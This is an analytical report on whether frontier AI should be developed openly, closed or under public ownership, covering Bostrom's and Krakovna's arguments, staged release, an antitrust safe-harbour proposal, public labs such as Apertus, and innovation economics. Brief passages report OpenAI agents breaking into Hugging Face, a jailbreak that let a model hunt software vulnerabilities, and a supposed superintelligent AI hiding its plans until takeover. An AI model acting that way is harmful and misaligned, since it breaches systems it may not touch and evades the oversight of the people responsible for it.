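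Closed weights do not protect against harm that a model does while its developer is still testing it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on unreleased models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the following month, accepted that the risks of internal development and testing grow as models become more capable. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." This makes the conflict of interest more serious, because outsiders know least about a model while only its developer can control it.

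Anthropic has some unusual checks on its management, including a Long-Term Benefit Trust with a formal role in governing the company. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as giving the founders and employees together the power to overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety.

Defenders of proprietary development reply that outsiders can check a developer's judgement without the developer releasing the weights. Anthropic has agreed to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for advice from external experts and for reporting serious safety incidents to outsiders. Both companies support some regulation but disagree about how much. Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports,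 and let the state's attorney general sue companies that failed to comply. In July 2026 OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements.

How well this reply works depends on what evaluators may do with their findings. Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they fear for their trade secrets (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, Anthropic lets new evaluators choose their methods and reach their own conclusions but keeps a right to comment on and approve their reports. OpenAI says it usually removes confidential information.

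The facts a company regards as trade secrets are often the ones that reveal a model's risks. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter calling for fully independent evaluations, broad access to models and protection for evaluators against retaliation by companies. A developer that agreed to all of this could still keep its weights closed and charge for access, but it would have to let outsiders publish some findings it would rather keep from competitors.

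## The case for sharing some components and withholding others

A developer that withholds the weights of its newest model can still publish its safety research, tell people what its models can do, or release an older model. Supporters of this approach think developers should decide separately whether to share each component, and reconsider as their systems become more capable. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) argued against both complete secrecy, which could let one organisation control advanced AI, and complete openness, which could give it to anyone who wanted to misuse it. She proposed that the leading companies agree on guidelines for what to share.

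### Bostrom's verdict on each component

Bostrom thought almost any extra openness would do good in the near term, because it spreads existing techniques cheaply. He reached different verdicts for the long term, when somebody might build AI more capable than people, by considering how each kind of openness affects two problems. The control problem is how to design AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that whoever controls such AI uses it for the common good.

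He is most wary of sharing science and source code at that stage. If all developers have the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and the race between them becomes closer. Suppose the leader needs six more months to build and test its safety controls after the rest of the system works. If its rivals are close behind, it may lose its lead by doing that work. He treats valuable data sets much the same way as code.

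He called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it does not reveal too much else. Developers get much clearer feedback on a system's performance than on its safety, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. Outside researchers can correct that bias. They may also care more about safety than insiders do, because everyone benefits from safety while the developer profits mainly from performance.

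Bostrom has mixed views on openness about AI capabilities. If people know what AI can do and what developers expect next, they can prepare, and they can invest more in safety when the danger is near. But in a simple model he built with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, developers who can see each other's progress take more risks, even if they learn nothing about how to build the technology. A developer might therefore inform only selected audiences, such as officials and scientists. Bostrom expects supporters of direct democracy to object that the issues are too important to leave to a few insiders.

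He generally welcomes openness about goals and governance. Such openness helps projects whose aims appeal to many people, and it can build trust between competitors. A developer that expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to cut corners to beat that rival.

Krakovna thought papers and data were safer to share than code, because readers often cannot reproduce a system from a paper alone. She also suggested publishing the objective function, the code that defines a system's goal, while withholding the optimisation code used to achieve it. The public could then judge the goal without being able to build the system. This would work less well for today's language models, whose behaviour depends heavily on their training data and on people's ratings of their answers. She objected to releasing all the code mainly because anyone with enough computing power could run it, a concern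 that today applies most directly to model weights.

### Open early and closed late

Bostrom's objection to publishing science and code depends on how soon the critical stage arrives. If it is far off, rivals would probably have acquired anything a developer publishes now by then, even if the developer had kept it secret. The developer could therefore publish freely while its systems are weak and stop when they become dangerous. It would get the near-term benefits of openness without making the final race closer.

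He objects that this plan removes one of the main reasons for openness, the hope that no small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. A developer that can stop sharing when its work becomes most valuable has not credibly promised to share those benefits. Credibility also matters for safety, because developers who expected a share even if they lost the race would have less motive to put speed first. They are unlikely to slow down in return for a promise that the leader can break. OpenAI's retreat from openness shows that developers do reverse such policies.

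A developer that bound itself to publish every future model would have to publish the dangerous ones too. It could promise to share money instead of technology. Bostrom lists cross-holdings of stock, in which companies own shares in one another, as one way to align developers' incentives. A shareholder can profit from a rival's AI whether or not the code is public, but people who own no shares would still have no guarantee of benefiting.

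He adds in a note that if opening a closed project is easier than closing an open one, a developer may do better to start closed, since it can still open the project later.

### Staged release and its variants

Staged release follows that order, because each new model starts closed and becomes more widely available as evidence of its safety accumulates. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes what a developer can do before publishing weights: offer monitored access through an API, let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's computers, and give vetted defenders early access. The company considers both whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it, so it might later release a model it holds back today.

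A staged release can end with public access to a model but not to its weights. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners in June 2026, at the US government's request, and launched it publicly on July 9. OpenAI did not release the weights to the public.

Under structured access, a developer gives chosen outsiders controlled use of a model. Anthropic did this with its Mythos Preview model, which members of the Project Glasswing consortium use to find security flaws in critical infrastructure. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* notes that members get exclusive access to a model that Anthropic describes as far more capable than anything publicly available. This access helps members defend their systems, but it could give them an advantage over competitors outside the consortium.

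Other developers release weights only if tests show that a model is below some level of danger. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in 2025 after concluding that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that this baseline shifts as new models are released and that OpenAI applied it without outside oversight. Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

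Thinking Machines used a similar baseline for its Inkling models, though it also had four outside organisations test Inkling, and it fine-tuned the model to try to bring out its most dangerous capabilities. Comparing a model to existing ones is risky because each release raises the baseline for the next. Through many small steps, developers could reach a level of danger that none of them would have accepted in one. *Beyond the Binary* instead recommends releasing weights only when there is credible evidence that the developer can mitigate the risks.

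A developer may also be able to remove the dangerous part of a model before releasing the rest. In a press release, AE Studio (2026) describes a training method, developed with Anthropic, that keeps knowledge of subjects such as advanced virology in separate modules, which the developer can delete before release. The company says the model behaved as if it had never learned the deleted material, even after simulated attackers tried to retrain it. If independent tests confirm this, developers could release some models they would now have to withhold. But the method requires them to know in advance which knowledge is dangerous.

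Supporters of open development think these compromises give outsiders too little. A commentary in AI Frontiers warns that keeping the best models behind paywalls because of speculative risks could create "digital feudalism". James Landay of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) says that open weights let people run a model, but that people cannot learn from the weights whether to trust it or how to build the next one.

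### The Manhattan Institute's proposal

In October 2026 Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer of the Manhattan Institute proposed a way to make regular open-weight releases an obligation. Their proposal concerns antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. The leading American developers have asked Congress for a safe harbour, a provision that would protect them from antitrust liability when they cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. The proposal would work as follows:

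1. A developer claims the safe harbour and may then cooperate with its competitors on safety and against theft and distillation.
2. In return, it commits to releasing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule.
3. Independent evaluators assess the risks of each version, and the developer releases it only if it passes.
4. Cloud companies compete to host the released models, which keeps them cheap. The developer keeps its most advanced models closed.

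The schedule matters because American open-weight releases are now voluntary and irregular, so a business that builds on one cannot count on a successor. The proposal gives this as a chief reason why developers choose Chinese models, which had 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. The proposal would also partly solve Bostrom's credibility problem, provided that a developer loses its legal protection if it stops releasing models. But it would not guarantee that developers share their most powerful systems, since those might fail the safety tests.

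Each release would have to outperform Chinese models, be safe enough to publish, and not threaten the developer's intellectual property. The paper argues that some models can meet all three conditions but concedes that the range is narrow. It cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that the best open Chinese models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If the lag is similar on other tasks, an American release would have to be less than about seven months behind the frontier to compete. A developer that depends on sales of its recent models might therefore have to give some away while customers were still paying for them. It could train a separate, weaker model for release, but that model would still have to outperform the Chinese ones.

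Developers must also want the safe harbour enough to accept this condition. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former antitrust officials doubt developers need one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning protection from competitors. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law already allows legitimate collaboration on safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse.

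Just Security disagrees, arguing that company lawyers won't let researchers contact researchers at other developers about security because the law is too unclear. The Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance. If the guidance reassured the lawyers, developers would have little reason to release models in exchange for a safe harbour.

Companies need legal protection more if they want to agree to slow down. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts could treat such an agreement as a restriction on output or innovation, and that existing statutes offer only partial protection. A safe harbour that covered these agreements would therefore be a better incentive, but it would also let the leading companies agree on how fast to compete.

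### Publishing safety findings without giving away capability

Developers can publish many safety findings without losing much of their competitive advantage. For example, a test that detects when a model is deceiving its users does little to help rivals train a stronger model.

Other findings improve both safety and performance. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop this method, which then helped turn language models into popular products. Bostrom also considered that the controls for an advanced system might depend on its particular design. If so, a developer could hardly explain its controls without revealing how the system works, and its reasons for secrecy would be strongest when outside help was most valuable.

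Some findings are risky to publish because they show people how to misuse a model. In June 2026 Amazon reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that let Anthropic's Fable 5 search for software vulnerabilities. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Anthropic built a system to detect and block such attempts before restoring access. A developer can fix a closed model before publishing the details of a jailbreak, but it cannot fix other people's copies of an open-weight model.

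Outsiders could do some safety research without access to frontier models. *Position* (2025) proposes requiring developers to release "analog" models, each a fraction of the size of a frontier model, after a set delay. It cites evidence that findings from small models often apply to larger ones. But analog models would be of little use for studying dangers that appear only in the largest systems.

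Cybersecurity provides a precedent for selective sharing. In 2014 US antitrust agencies said that companies could usually share technical information about attacks and defences, which they distinguished from information about prices, output and strategic plans. This distinction is harder to draw in AI when a safety finding also reveals what a competitor is about to release. Outsiders also can't easily verify how much a company shares, as Krakovna noted. They may be unable to tell whether it withheld a finding to avoid helping rivals or to avoid embarrassment.

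### Who decides when to close

If developers choose when to stop sharing, they have a financial reason to stop once their work becomes valuable, which may be long before it becomes dangerous. They can call the decision caution whether the reason is money or danger. Bostrom expected most groups to regard themselves as exceptionally altruistic and safety-minded whether or not they were. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that people regard Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as an attempt to be responsible, but objects that the public has to rely on the discretion of a few executives.

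A government could decide instead. The US government barred foreign use of Fable 5 three days after the model's release. Anthropic could not distinguish citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1. The company called the jailbreak narrow and asked for consistently applied standards. The government has since set up a voluntary review of new models, but Tech Policy Press reports that it apparently excludes open-weight ones. If so, the review omits the models that developers cannot withdraw after release. Hatheway also doubts that a review shaped by AI companies and intelligence agencies would be independent.

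Developers could agree on a common safety threshold, but AI Central points out that a company that helps set one gains influence over when its competitors can release their models. Bostrom suggested that a trusted neutral body could monitor progress at different organisations and help settle disagreements.

Whoever decides also needs to know how much evidence to wait for. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues for acting before any harm occurs only when the first warning would come too late. A takeover by superintelligent AI meets this test, because the AI would try to hide its plans until it could succeed. Criminal hacking with open-weight models does not, presumably because the first attacks would leave time to respond. An engineered pandemic is a harder case, because the first attack could be catastrophic.

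## The case for public or shared ownership

A company answers to its owners when it decides whether to keep sharing its models. Some people therefore want the public to own AI developers, or want ownership spread much more widely. They think who owns and controls a developer matters more than whether people can download its weights. A download lets people use one model but gives them no say in what the developer builds next, no share of the profits and no right to the next model.

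*Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, ranks AI projects on six levels by how accessible they are, whether they serve a public purpose and who controls them. Meta's PyTorch, a code library for building models, is on the lowest level because the public has little control over it, although anyone can use it for free. Ai2's OLMo is on the fifth level because Ai2 publishes everything but relies on commercial computers. Spain's Alia is on the highest level, with public data, models and computers. The ranking does not measure how well a model works.

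Public ownership does not guarantee public control. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, recalls that Harry Truman, President Roosevelt's vice-president, did not know about the Manhattan Project until after Roosevelt's death. Bostrom adds that if the United States nationalised the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do roughly any intellectual task a person can, 95.8% of the world's people would have no stake in it.

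### A public laboratory that publishes everything

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built the Apertus models with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, whose larger model has 70 billion weights. The team trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), using up to 4,096 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that most AI developers use. They published the weights, the training code, intermediate versions of the model, their tests and the scripts for reconstructing the training data.

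The best argument for this design is that a laboratory that does not depend on sales loses no income by publishing. It can also accept limits that a commercial developer might avoid. The Apertus team left out web pages whose owners had told AI companies not to collect them, and applied those refusals to copies collected years earlier. Outsiders can check this because the team published its scripts.

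Imanol Schlag, who co-leads the project, also argues that Switzerland cannot count on access to foreign AI. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* cites the US order that cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026 as an example. Sieker and colleagues want governments to ensure that the world always has at least one fully open model nearly as capable as the best proprietary ones. That would protect people who depend on AI even if every company closed its models.

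### An international laboratory modelled on CERN

CERN is the physics laboratory near Geneva where European countries jointly pay for particle accelerators. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* describes how a similar laboratory could develop AI. The founding members would be countries in the EU and the European Economic Area, along with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Their representatives would form the board and decide strategy, and researchers would run the programmes. Companies could advise the board but would have no vote.

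This laboratory would at first release its models openly. Once models became too risky for that, it would license their weights to qualified firms in return for funding. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models private and run those models for customers on its own computers. Partial members could join less sensitive work, but only full members would have access to the rest.

The strongest reason for such a laboratory is that it could do expensive research that others neglect. Universities rarely have enough computing power to study the largest models, and companies have more reason to improve products than to find out why a model behaves as it does. The Centre would reserve at least a quarter of the laboratory's spending on staff and computing for basic research into such questions.

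### A closed project that shares its benefits

Intelsat was a consortium of governments that built a global satellite network. Its members held shares, received a financial return, and voted roughly in proportion to how much they invested in and used the system. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes an AGI project that borrows heavily from this model. Every country with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the board, and votes would depend on each country's stake.

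Forethought, a research organisation, thinks most of the gains would come from giving the project a monopoly on AGI and preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. The project would struggle to keep a monopoly if it published its methods, so this design requires secrecy. Members would share returns and control, but outsiders could not copy the technology.

This arrangement appeals most to people who believe both that AGI will be very dangerous and that whoever controls it will dominate everyone else. A national project could keep the methods secret but would leave one government in charge. A public laboratory that published its methods would give them to everyone, including people who want to misuse them. If AGI is more like an ordinary technology, there is much less reason to accept a monopoly.

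### A private company with owners worldwide

Bostrom proposes keeping AI companies private but encouraging people, pension funds and governments everywhere to buy their shares. The host government would regulate the companies and could stop them from releasing a dangerous product, but would promise not to seize them. He calls the model "basically the status quo", improved in some respects, and says he favors it without great conviction.

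In his main example, shares carry one, ten or a thousand votes. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. Only citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI could buy the others, and the company could reserve the thousand-vote shares for founders and other key parties. Investors from any one country might own up to about 20% of the company.

Bostrom's best argument for his proposal is that it could happen soon, because it relies on property law that investors already trust, needs no treaty and uses mostly private money. It would also give powerful people in many countries a financial reason to oppose nationalisation.

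Bostrom also argues that worldwide share ownership would be fairer than a national project. He estimates its Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything, at 0.90 to 0.92. For an American national project it would be 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and the estimate for shares covers ownership but not votes. If founders held 1% of a company's shares, with a thousand votes each, and everyone else's shares had one vote each, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom says his numbers are only illustrations and that votes should ideally be spread widely, but his fairness argument depends on companies doing that.

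| Design | Who pays | Who decides | Who may use the results | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public laboratory, such as Apertus | Public research institutions | The researchers and their institutions | Anyone | Almost nothing |
| CERN for AI | The EU, member countries and some companies | A board of member countries | Anyone at first, then licensed firms or paying customers | Sensitive research and the weights of the most dangerous models |
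| Closed international project | Mainly member governments | Governments, with votes weighted by investment | Whoever the members allow, with returns shared among them | Methods and weights |
| Open Global Investment | Private and public investors worldwide | Shareholders and directors, under the host government's rules | Customers, with profits going to shareholders | Whatever the company chooses to withhold |

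### Shares and promises

A shareholder is entitled to part of a company's profits but has no right to inspect, copy or even use its model. Bostrom accepts that the United States might restrict exports of advanced AI to countries whose citizens had invested in it. Those citizens would still receive dividends, but their countries would not get the technology, so he expects rivals such as China to keep building their own AI.

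He also accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence as individual investors. Governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for them, and governments could tax the profits and spend the money on public services.

A company or its owners could instead promise to give away part of a future fortune. Bostrom considers an extreme case in which AI lets people settle space. If one owner of 1,000 galaxies gave away 0.1% of them, everyone alive today could have ten solar systems. On that view, one slightly generous owner would be enough, so hardly anyone needs shares now. But the fortune may never appear, and the owners may become less generous once they have it. Such a distant promise is also unlikely to reassure a government that fears falling behind today.

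Shares give their holders a clearer claim than a promise would, and investors who can't tell which company will win can buy shares in several. Countries and companies that own parts of one another's projects may also have less reason to race. However, shares are worth little if the host government can confiscate them. Bostrom suggests guarding against this by spreading data centres across several countries, or by giving a group of countries digital keys so that the computers run only while enough of those countries consent. The second idea would let foreign governments jointly shut down American data centres, which the United States seems unlikely to accept.

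### Slow decisions

Critics of international projects say that governments take too long to agree. Bostrom notes that no international organisation runs a frontier AI project, and that no national government is publicly known to run one. He expects a treaty to take years, and thinks fast-moving AI will require executives who can decide without waiting for new rules.

The Centre for Future Generations replies that the EU does not need a new treaty because it could set up a joint undertaking, a public-private body under existing law. The EU used this form for EuroHPC, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers and began work ten months after the Commission proposed it. But EuroHPC later struggled to hire staff, which the Centre attributes to unclear governance. The Centre would also keep national representatives out of daily decisions.

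Europe's own attempt supports the critics so far. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised a "CERN for AI" in July 2024. Sixteen months later, the Commission launched RAISE, a research network spread across Europe. Science|Business reports that the Commission intends RAISE to fulfil the promise. The Centre for Future Generations objected that the network was slow-moving, would probably work by consensus and was not set up to advance the frontier.

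### Control by the largest funder

The largest funders may expect the most say in decisions. The Centre for Future Generations worries that member countries would steer money towards their own industries. It proposes limiting them to strategic decisions, having independent experts advise the board, and requiring large majorities for major changes. These rules would restrain a country that wanted more contracts, but would be less effective if it threatened to stop paying.

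Under the Intelsat model, the largest investor gets the most votes by design. The United States dominated the original Intelsat at first, though other countries gained power over time. Intelsat also had a chamber in which each country had one vote, and some decisions needed a supermajority.

Bostrom's limit on each country's shareholding addresses the same problem, but fund managers can also accumulate votes. He cites research finding that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street control about 25% of the votes in the largest American listed companies. He compares them to elected politicians, who also make decisions for many people. The comparison is too favorable to the fund managers, because people usually choose an index fund for its fees and returns and may not know how it votes on AI.

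### One project with a monopoly

The first project to build AGI might become more powerful than the governments that created it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* speculates that such a project could quickly disarm every other military and stop anyone else from building a competing system. The project might then choose to share power, for example by releasing its models, but nobody could force it to.

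Forethought replies that a monopoly might be safer than a race if several countries controlled it. This argument holds only if the project still follows its voting rules once it has the power to ignore them. Forethought's proposal tries to keep major decisions reversible, which would leave governments some room to correct mistakes.

A joint project would not automatically have a monopoly, just as Intelsat did not stop the Soviet Union and its allies from creating their own network, Intersputnik. To create one, governments would also have to ban competing AGI projects, which Bostrom doubts they are willing to do. He doesn't say whether his own model should have one company or several. Having several would avoid a monopoly but keep the competition that Forethought wants to end. The objection to monopoly applies least to a public laboratory that publishes everything, because others can copy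 its work.

### Too little money and computing power

The Centre for Future Generations estimated in 2024 that its proposed laboratory would need €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The Commission gave RAISE €107 million (CADE, *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*), roughly one three-hundredth of the total the Centre estimated. The Commission planned to double the yearly AI spending of its main research programme to more than €3 billion (ERA Portal Austria, 2025), but that money supports projects across Europe.

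Even the full €35 billion would be small beside private spending. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, and Anthropic has computing commitments of at least $417 billion. The EU also funds "AI factories", public computing centres for researchers and small companies. It capped its investment in computers for each centre at €400 million, enough for about 5,000 leading chips, while private developers were building clusters with more than 100,000.

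The Centre replies that money matters less than it used to. It points to DeepSeek, which built strong models with fewer resources than its American rivals. This shows that a cheaper project can come close to the frontier, but not that it can lead. Sieker and colleagues have a more modest goal. They want public money to sustain an open alternative, which they do not expect to beat commercial laboratories at everything.

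By that standard, Apertus is a partial success. In its developers' own tests, the first version was the strongest open model of its size on multilingual benchmarks. A year after its launch, Apertus had passed four million downloads, but weaknesses on key tasks still made it less competitive (Ibrahim, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, 2026). Version 1.5, released in July 2026, can also process images and sound. DCOD's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to an outside company. A newsroom in Basel runs it locally to search cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves.

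Apertus also lacks the volume of user feedback that commercial developers collect. Since September 2026, users of Proton's Lumo assistant have been able to choose Apertus and opt in to sharing anonymised conversations with its researchers.

The EU has chosen a consortium called EUROPA to build an openly available model with more than 400 billion weights, nearly six times as many as the larger Apertus model. The European Commission's goal is for the model to perform at the forefront of global AI. EUROPA won up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The Italian company Domyn leads the project, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*, so the public does not fully control it.

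The Swiss team is training Apertus 2.0 on thousands of GPUs and plans to release it in 2027. Schlag says it will be the largest model that the project's own computers can train, so a bigger one would require Switzerland to buy more chips or share the cost with other countries.

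## Whether non-proprietary development speeds up progress

Most AI developers depend on sales, though Apertus does not. When a developer that depends on sales publishes an idea, the rest of the field can use it immediately, but the developer has less money and less reason to look for new ideas.

Economists describe this as a trade-off between static and dynamic efficiency. Static efficiency means making the best use of existing ideas. Letting one more person use an algorithm costs almost nothing, so charging for it shuts out some people who would have benefited. Dynamic efficiency means producing good new ideas over time, which somebody has to pay for. Bostrom traces the trade-off to Joseph Schumpeter's 1942 work. In this tradition, monopoly profits make current products more expensive but reward companies for inventing new ones. Kenneth Arrow added in 1962 that a company in a competitive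 market captures little of the value of its ideas, so it will do too little research.

Openness could therefore slow progress and still leave people better off, because they would get existing technology sooner and more cheaply. Bostrom thinks this is plausible if the slowdown is slight. Suppose a technology improves by 10% a year under secrecy and 9% under openness. After ten years the open version is about 9% worse, which free access might easily make up for. If openness cut the rate to 5%, the open version would be 37% worse after ten years, and the gap would keep growing.

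### What innovators earn without exclusive rights

A company that gives up exclusive rights to its research can still profit from it. Copying an idea takes time and effort, even when the company has explained it, so the company has a head start during which it may be the only seller. It also knows before anyone else that something has become possible, and can invest accordingly.

Doing research also helps a company understand other people's research, an ability economists call absorptive capacity. A laboratory that stopped doing its own experiments would save money, but its staff would soon struggle to use what other laboratories publish.

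Complementary assets are another source of income. Bostrom gives the example of a mining company that invents a way to extract ore it could not reach before. The company profits from its own ore even if competitors copy the technique, though usually less than if they had to pay for a licence.

Researchers benefit from publishing because a good paper or a useful piece of free software shows other employers what they can do. This matters most to talented young people who are not yet well known. A laboratory that wants to hire them therefore has a reason to let them publish, even if it has no interest in helping the field. Bostrom notes that this is a reason to avoid secrecy but not patents.

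These rewards suit some kinds of work better than others. Reputation may be enough to get a researcher to write up a new algorithm, but it will not pay for a training run that costs billions of dollars.

### A worked example

Suppose an advance costs a laboratory 100 to develop, in any unit of money. While the laboratory is the only one to have it, the advance earns 10 a month. It also adds 30 to the value of the laboratory's complementary assets, whether or not rivals have it too. If the head start lasts T months, the laboratory's profit is:

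10T + 30 − 100

The laboratory breaks even when T is 7. Without the complementary assets it would need ten months.

| Situation | Earned during the head start | Gain in complementary assets | Cost | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory keeps the advance secret and rivals take 12 months to match it | 120 | 30 | 100 | +50 |
| It publishes after four months and rivals take three more to copy it | 70 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
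| It publishes at once and rivals take three months to copy it | 30 | 30 | 100 | −40 |
| Four laboratories split the cost and all use the advance at once | 0 | 30 each | 25 each | +5 each |

A laboratory that expected to lose 40 would not develop the advance, so there would be nothing to publish. But it does not need to keep the work secret permanently. It can publish after four months without losing money, because rivals need another three months to copy the work. A six-month delay, like Google DeepMind's embargo on some papers, would leave it with a profit of 20.

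Openness might also make the complementary assets more valuable, for example by bringing customers to the laboratory's cloud service. If that raised the gain from 30 to 70, the laboratory could publish immediately and still break even.

The last row of the table covers the case where four laboratories each have complementary assets that would gain 30 in value from a project costing 100. Together they would gain 120, but none would pay the whole cost alone. If they share it equally, each pays 25 and comes out 5 ahead. Each would still prefer to let the other three pay, since it would then gain 30 for nothing. The other three would have to pay about 33 each, more than they would gain, so they would drop the project.

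Suppose a shared project is worthwhile only if at least four laboratories split the cost. If there are exactly four, they could agree that nobody pays unless everybody does, and each would know that the project depended on its share. If there were five, one could refuse and the other four would still find the project worthwhile, so every laboratory would have a reason to refuse. Companies do share costs in practice, however. According to Bostrom, many open-source projects now serve mainly as joint research ventures between large companies.

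### One open laboratory and a rule for everyone

When one laboratory chooses to publish an idea, the field gains that idea and may lose nothing, because rivals can still profit from their own secrets. A rule requiring every laboratory to publish can slow progress, because none of them could then profit from keeping their discoveries secret.

Suppose a law requires all four laboratories in the example to publish everything immediately, and they can copy one another without delay. A laboratory that develops an advance spends 100 to gain 30, while each of the others gains 30 from that advance without spending anything on it. Developing an advance therefore loses money for the laboratory that does it, and the law can't force any laboratory to develop one.

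Real laws would have weaker effects than this one, because copying takes time. A rule requiring openness would also let each laboratory build on the others' results and save them from repeating one another's work or negotiating over patents. Bostrom concludes that such a rule could speed up or slow down progress, depending on the circumstances and the kind of openness it required.

Saint-Paul (2003), in *Growth Effects Of Nonproprietary Innovation*, found that philanthropists who give their inventions away may lower long-run growth and even leave people worse off. In the model, companies invent products for profit and sell them at monopoly prices, while anyone can buy the philanthropists' products for what they cost to make. The free inventions lead companies to invent less. If ten free inventions led companies to abandon fifteen of their own, the economy would end up with five fewer inventions.

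This result holds only for some values of the model's parameters. Saint-Paul notes that the harm would be greater if philanthropists sometimes produced their own versions of things companies already sold. In a growth model by the economist Spinesi, public research also crowds out private effort, but growth can still rise if companies learn enough from the public work.

These models suggest that the effect on progress depends on what a developer gives away. An open-weight chatbot competes directly with the chatbots that other developers sell, as in Saint-Paul's model. A paper on how to train models more cheaply fits Spinesi's model better, because other developers can use it in their own products. Bostrom similarly thinks a philanthropic funder would probably speed up progress by publishing theory or better methods, but he is less sure about a free product that competes with commercial ones.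 Open weights can belong to both categories, because a model that takes customers from one company may be a starting point for another company's research.

### What happened when inventions became free to use

Theory does not settle the question, so economists have looked for cases where an outside event removed exclusive rights from some inventions but not from similar ones.

*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) studied the sequencing of the human genome, in which scientists worked out the order of the chemical units in human DNA. The publicly funded Human Genome Project put every gene it sequenced in the public domain. A private company, Celera, published a draft genome in 2001 but restricted the use of genes that only it had sequenced, which made up 1,682 of the 27,882 genes in the study. Academics could use the data for non-commercial research. Drug companies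 reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it again, which it had done for all of Celera's genes by 2003.

By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to human traits, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

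Celera's restrictions might not have caused all of this difference. The public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early, such as the one for Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes may have been less interesting to begin with. Williams therefore followed individual genes over time and found that research on them increased when the restrictions ended. She also compared Celera's genes with one another. The public project freed 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003 by sequencing them again, and earlier research on a gene did not predict which year it would become free. Scientists knew less about the genes that had stayed restricted for the extra year, and a gap remained several years later. Williams estimates that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%.

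Williams did not estimate whether Celera sped up the sequencing itself. After the company announced its plans in 1998, the public project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credited the competition. The prospect of exclusive rights may therefore have sped up the sequencing, even though the rights themselves slowed later work. Williams suggests that a lump-sum payment to Celera might have avoided that slowdown.

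A developer that sells access to a closed model is much like Celera. The gene study suggests that even short-lived exclusive rights can do lasting damage, so a closed model could hold back research even if rivals soon catch up. But a researcher who can't use one AI model can often use a similar one, which isn't possible with human genes. Exclusive rights over a single model should therefore block less research than exclusive rights over a gene.

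*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) studied access to genetically engineered laboratory mice. DuPont controlled patents on two techniques for engineering them, Cre-lox and Onco. It restricted how academics could use the mice and claimed rights over later discoveries made with them. In 1998 and 1999 it signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that dropped these claims and gave academics free licences. The agreements did not affect mice made by other methods.

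The researchers found the paper that introduced each of 2,171 kinds of mice, 130 of them made with DuPont's techniques. They compared how often other scientists cited these papers before and after the agreements. Any change in the DuPont group that did not also occur among the other mice was probably due to the agreements. Citations of the DuPont group's papers rose, by 20 to 40% according to Williams's account of an earlier version of the study. Most of the additional citations came from scientists who had not used that kind of mouse before, and their papers covered subjects that earlier work on the mouse had not.

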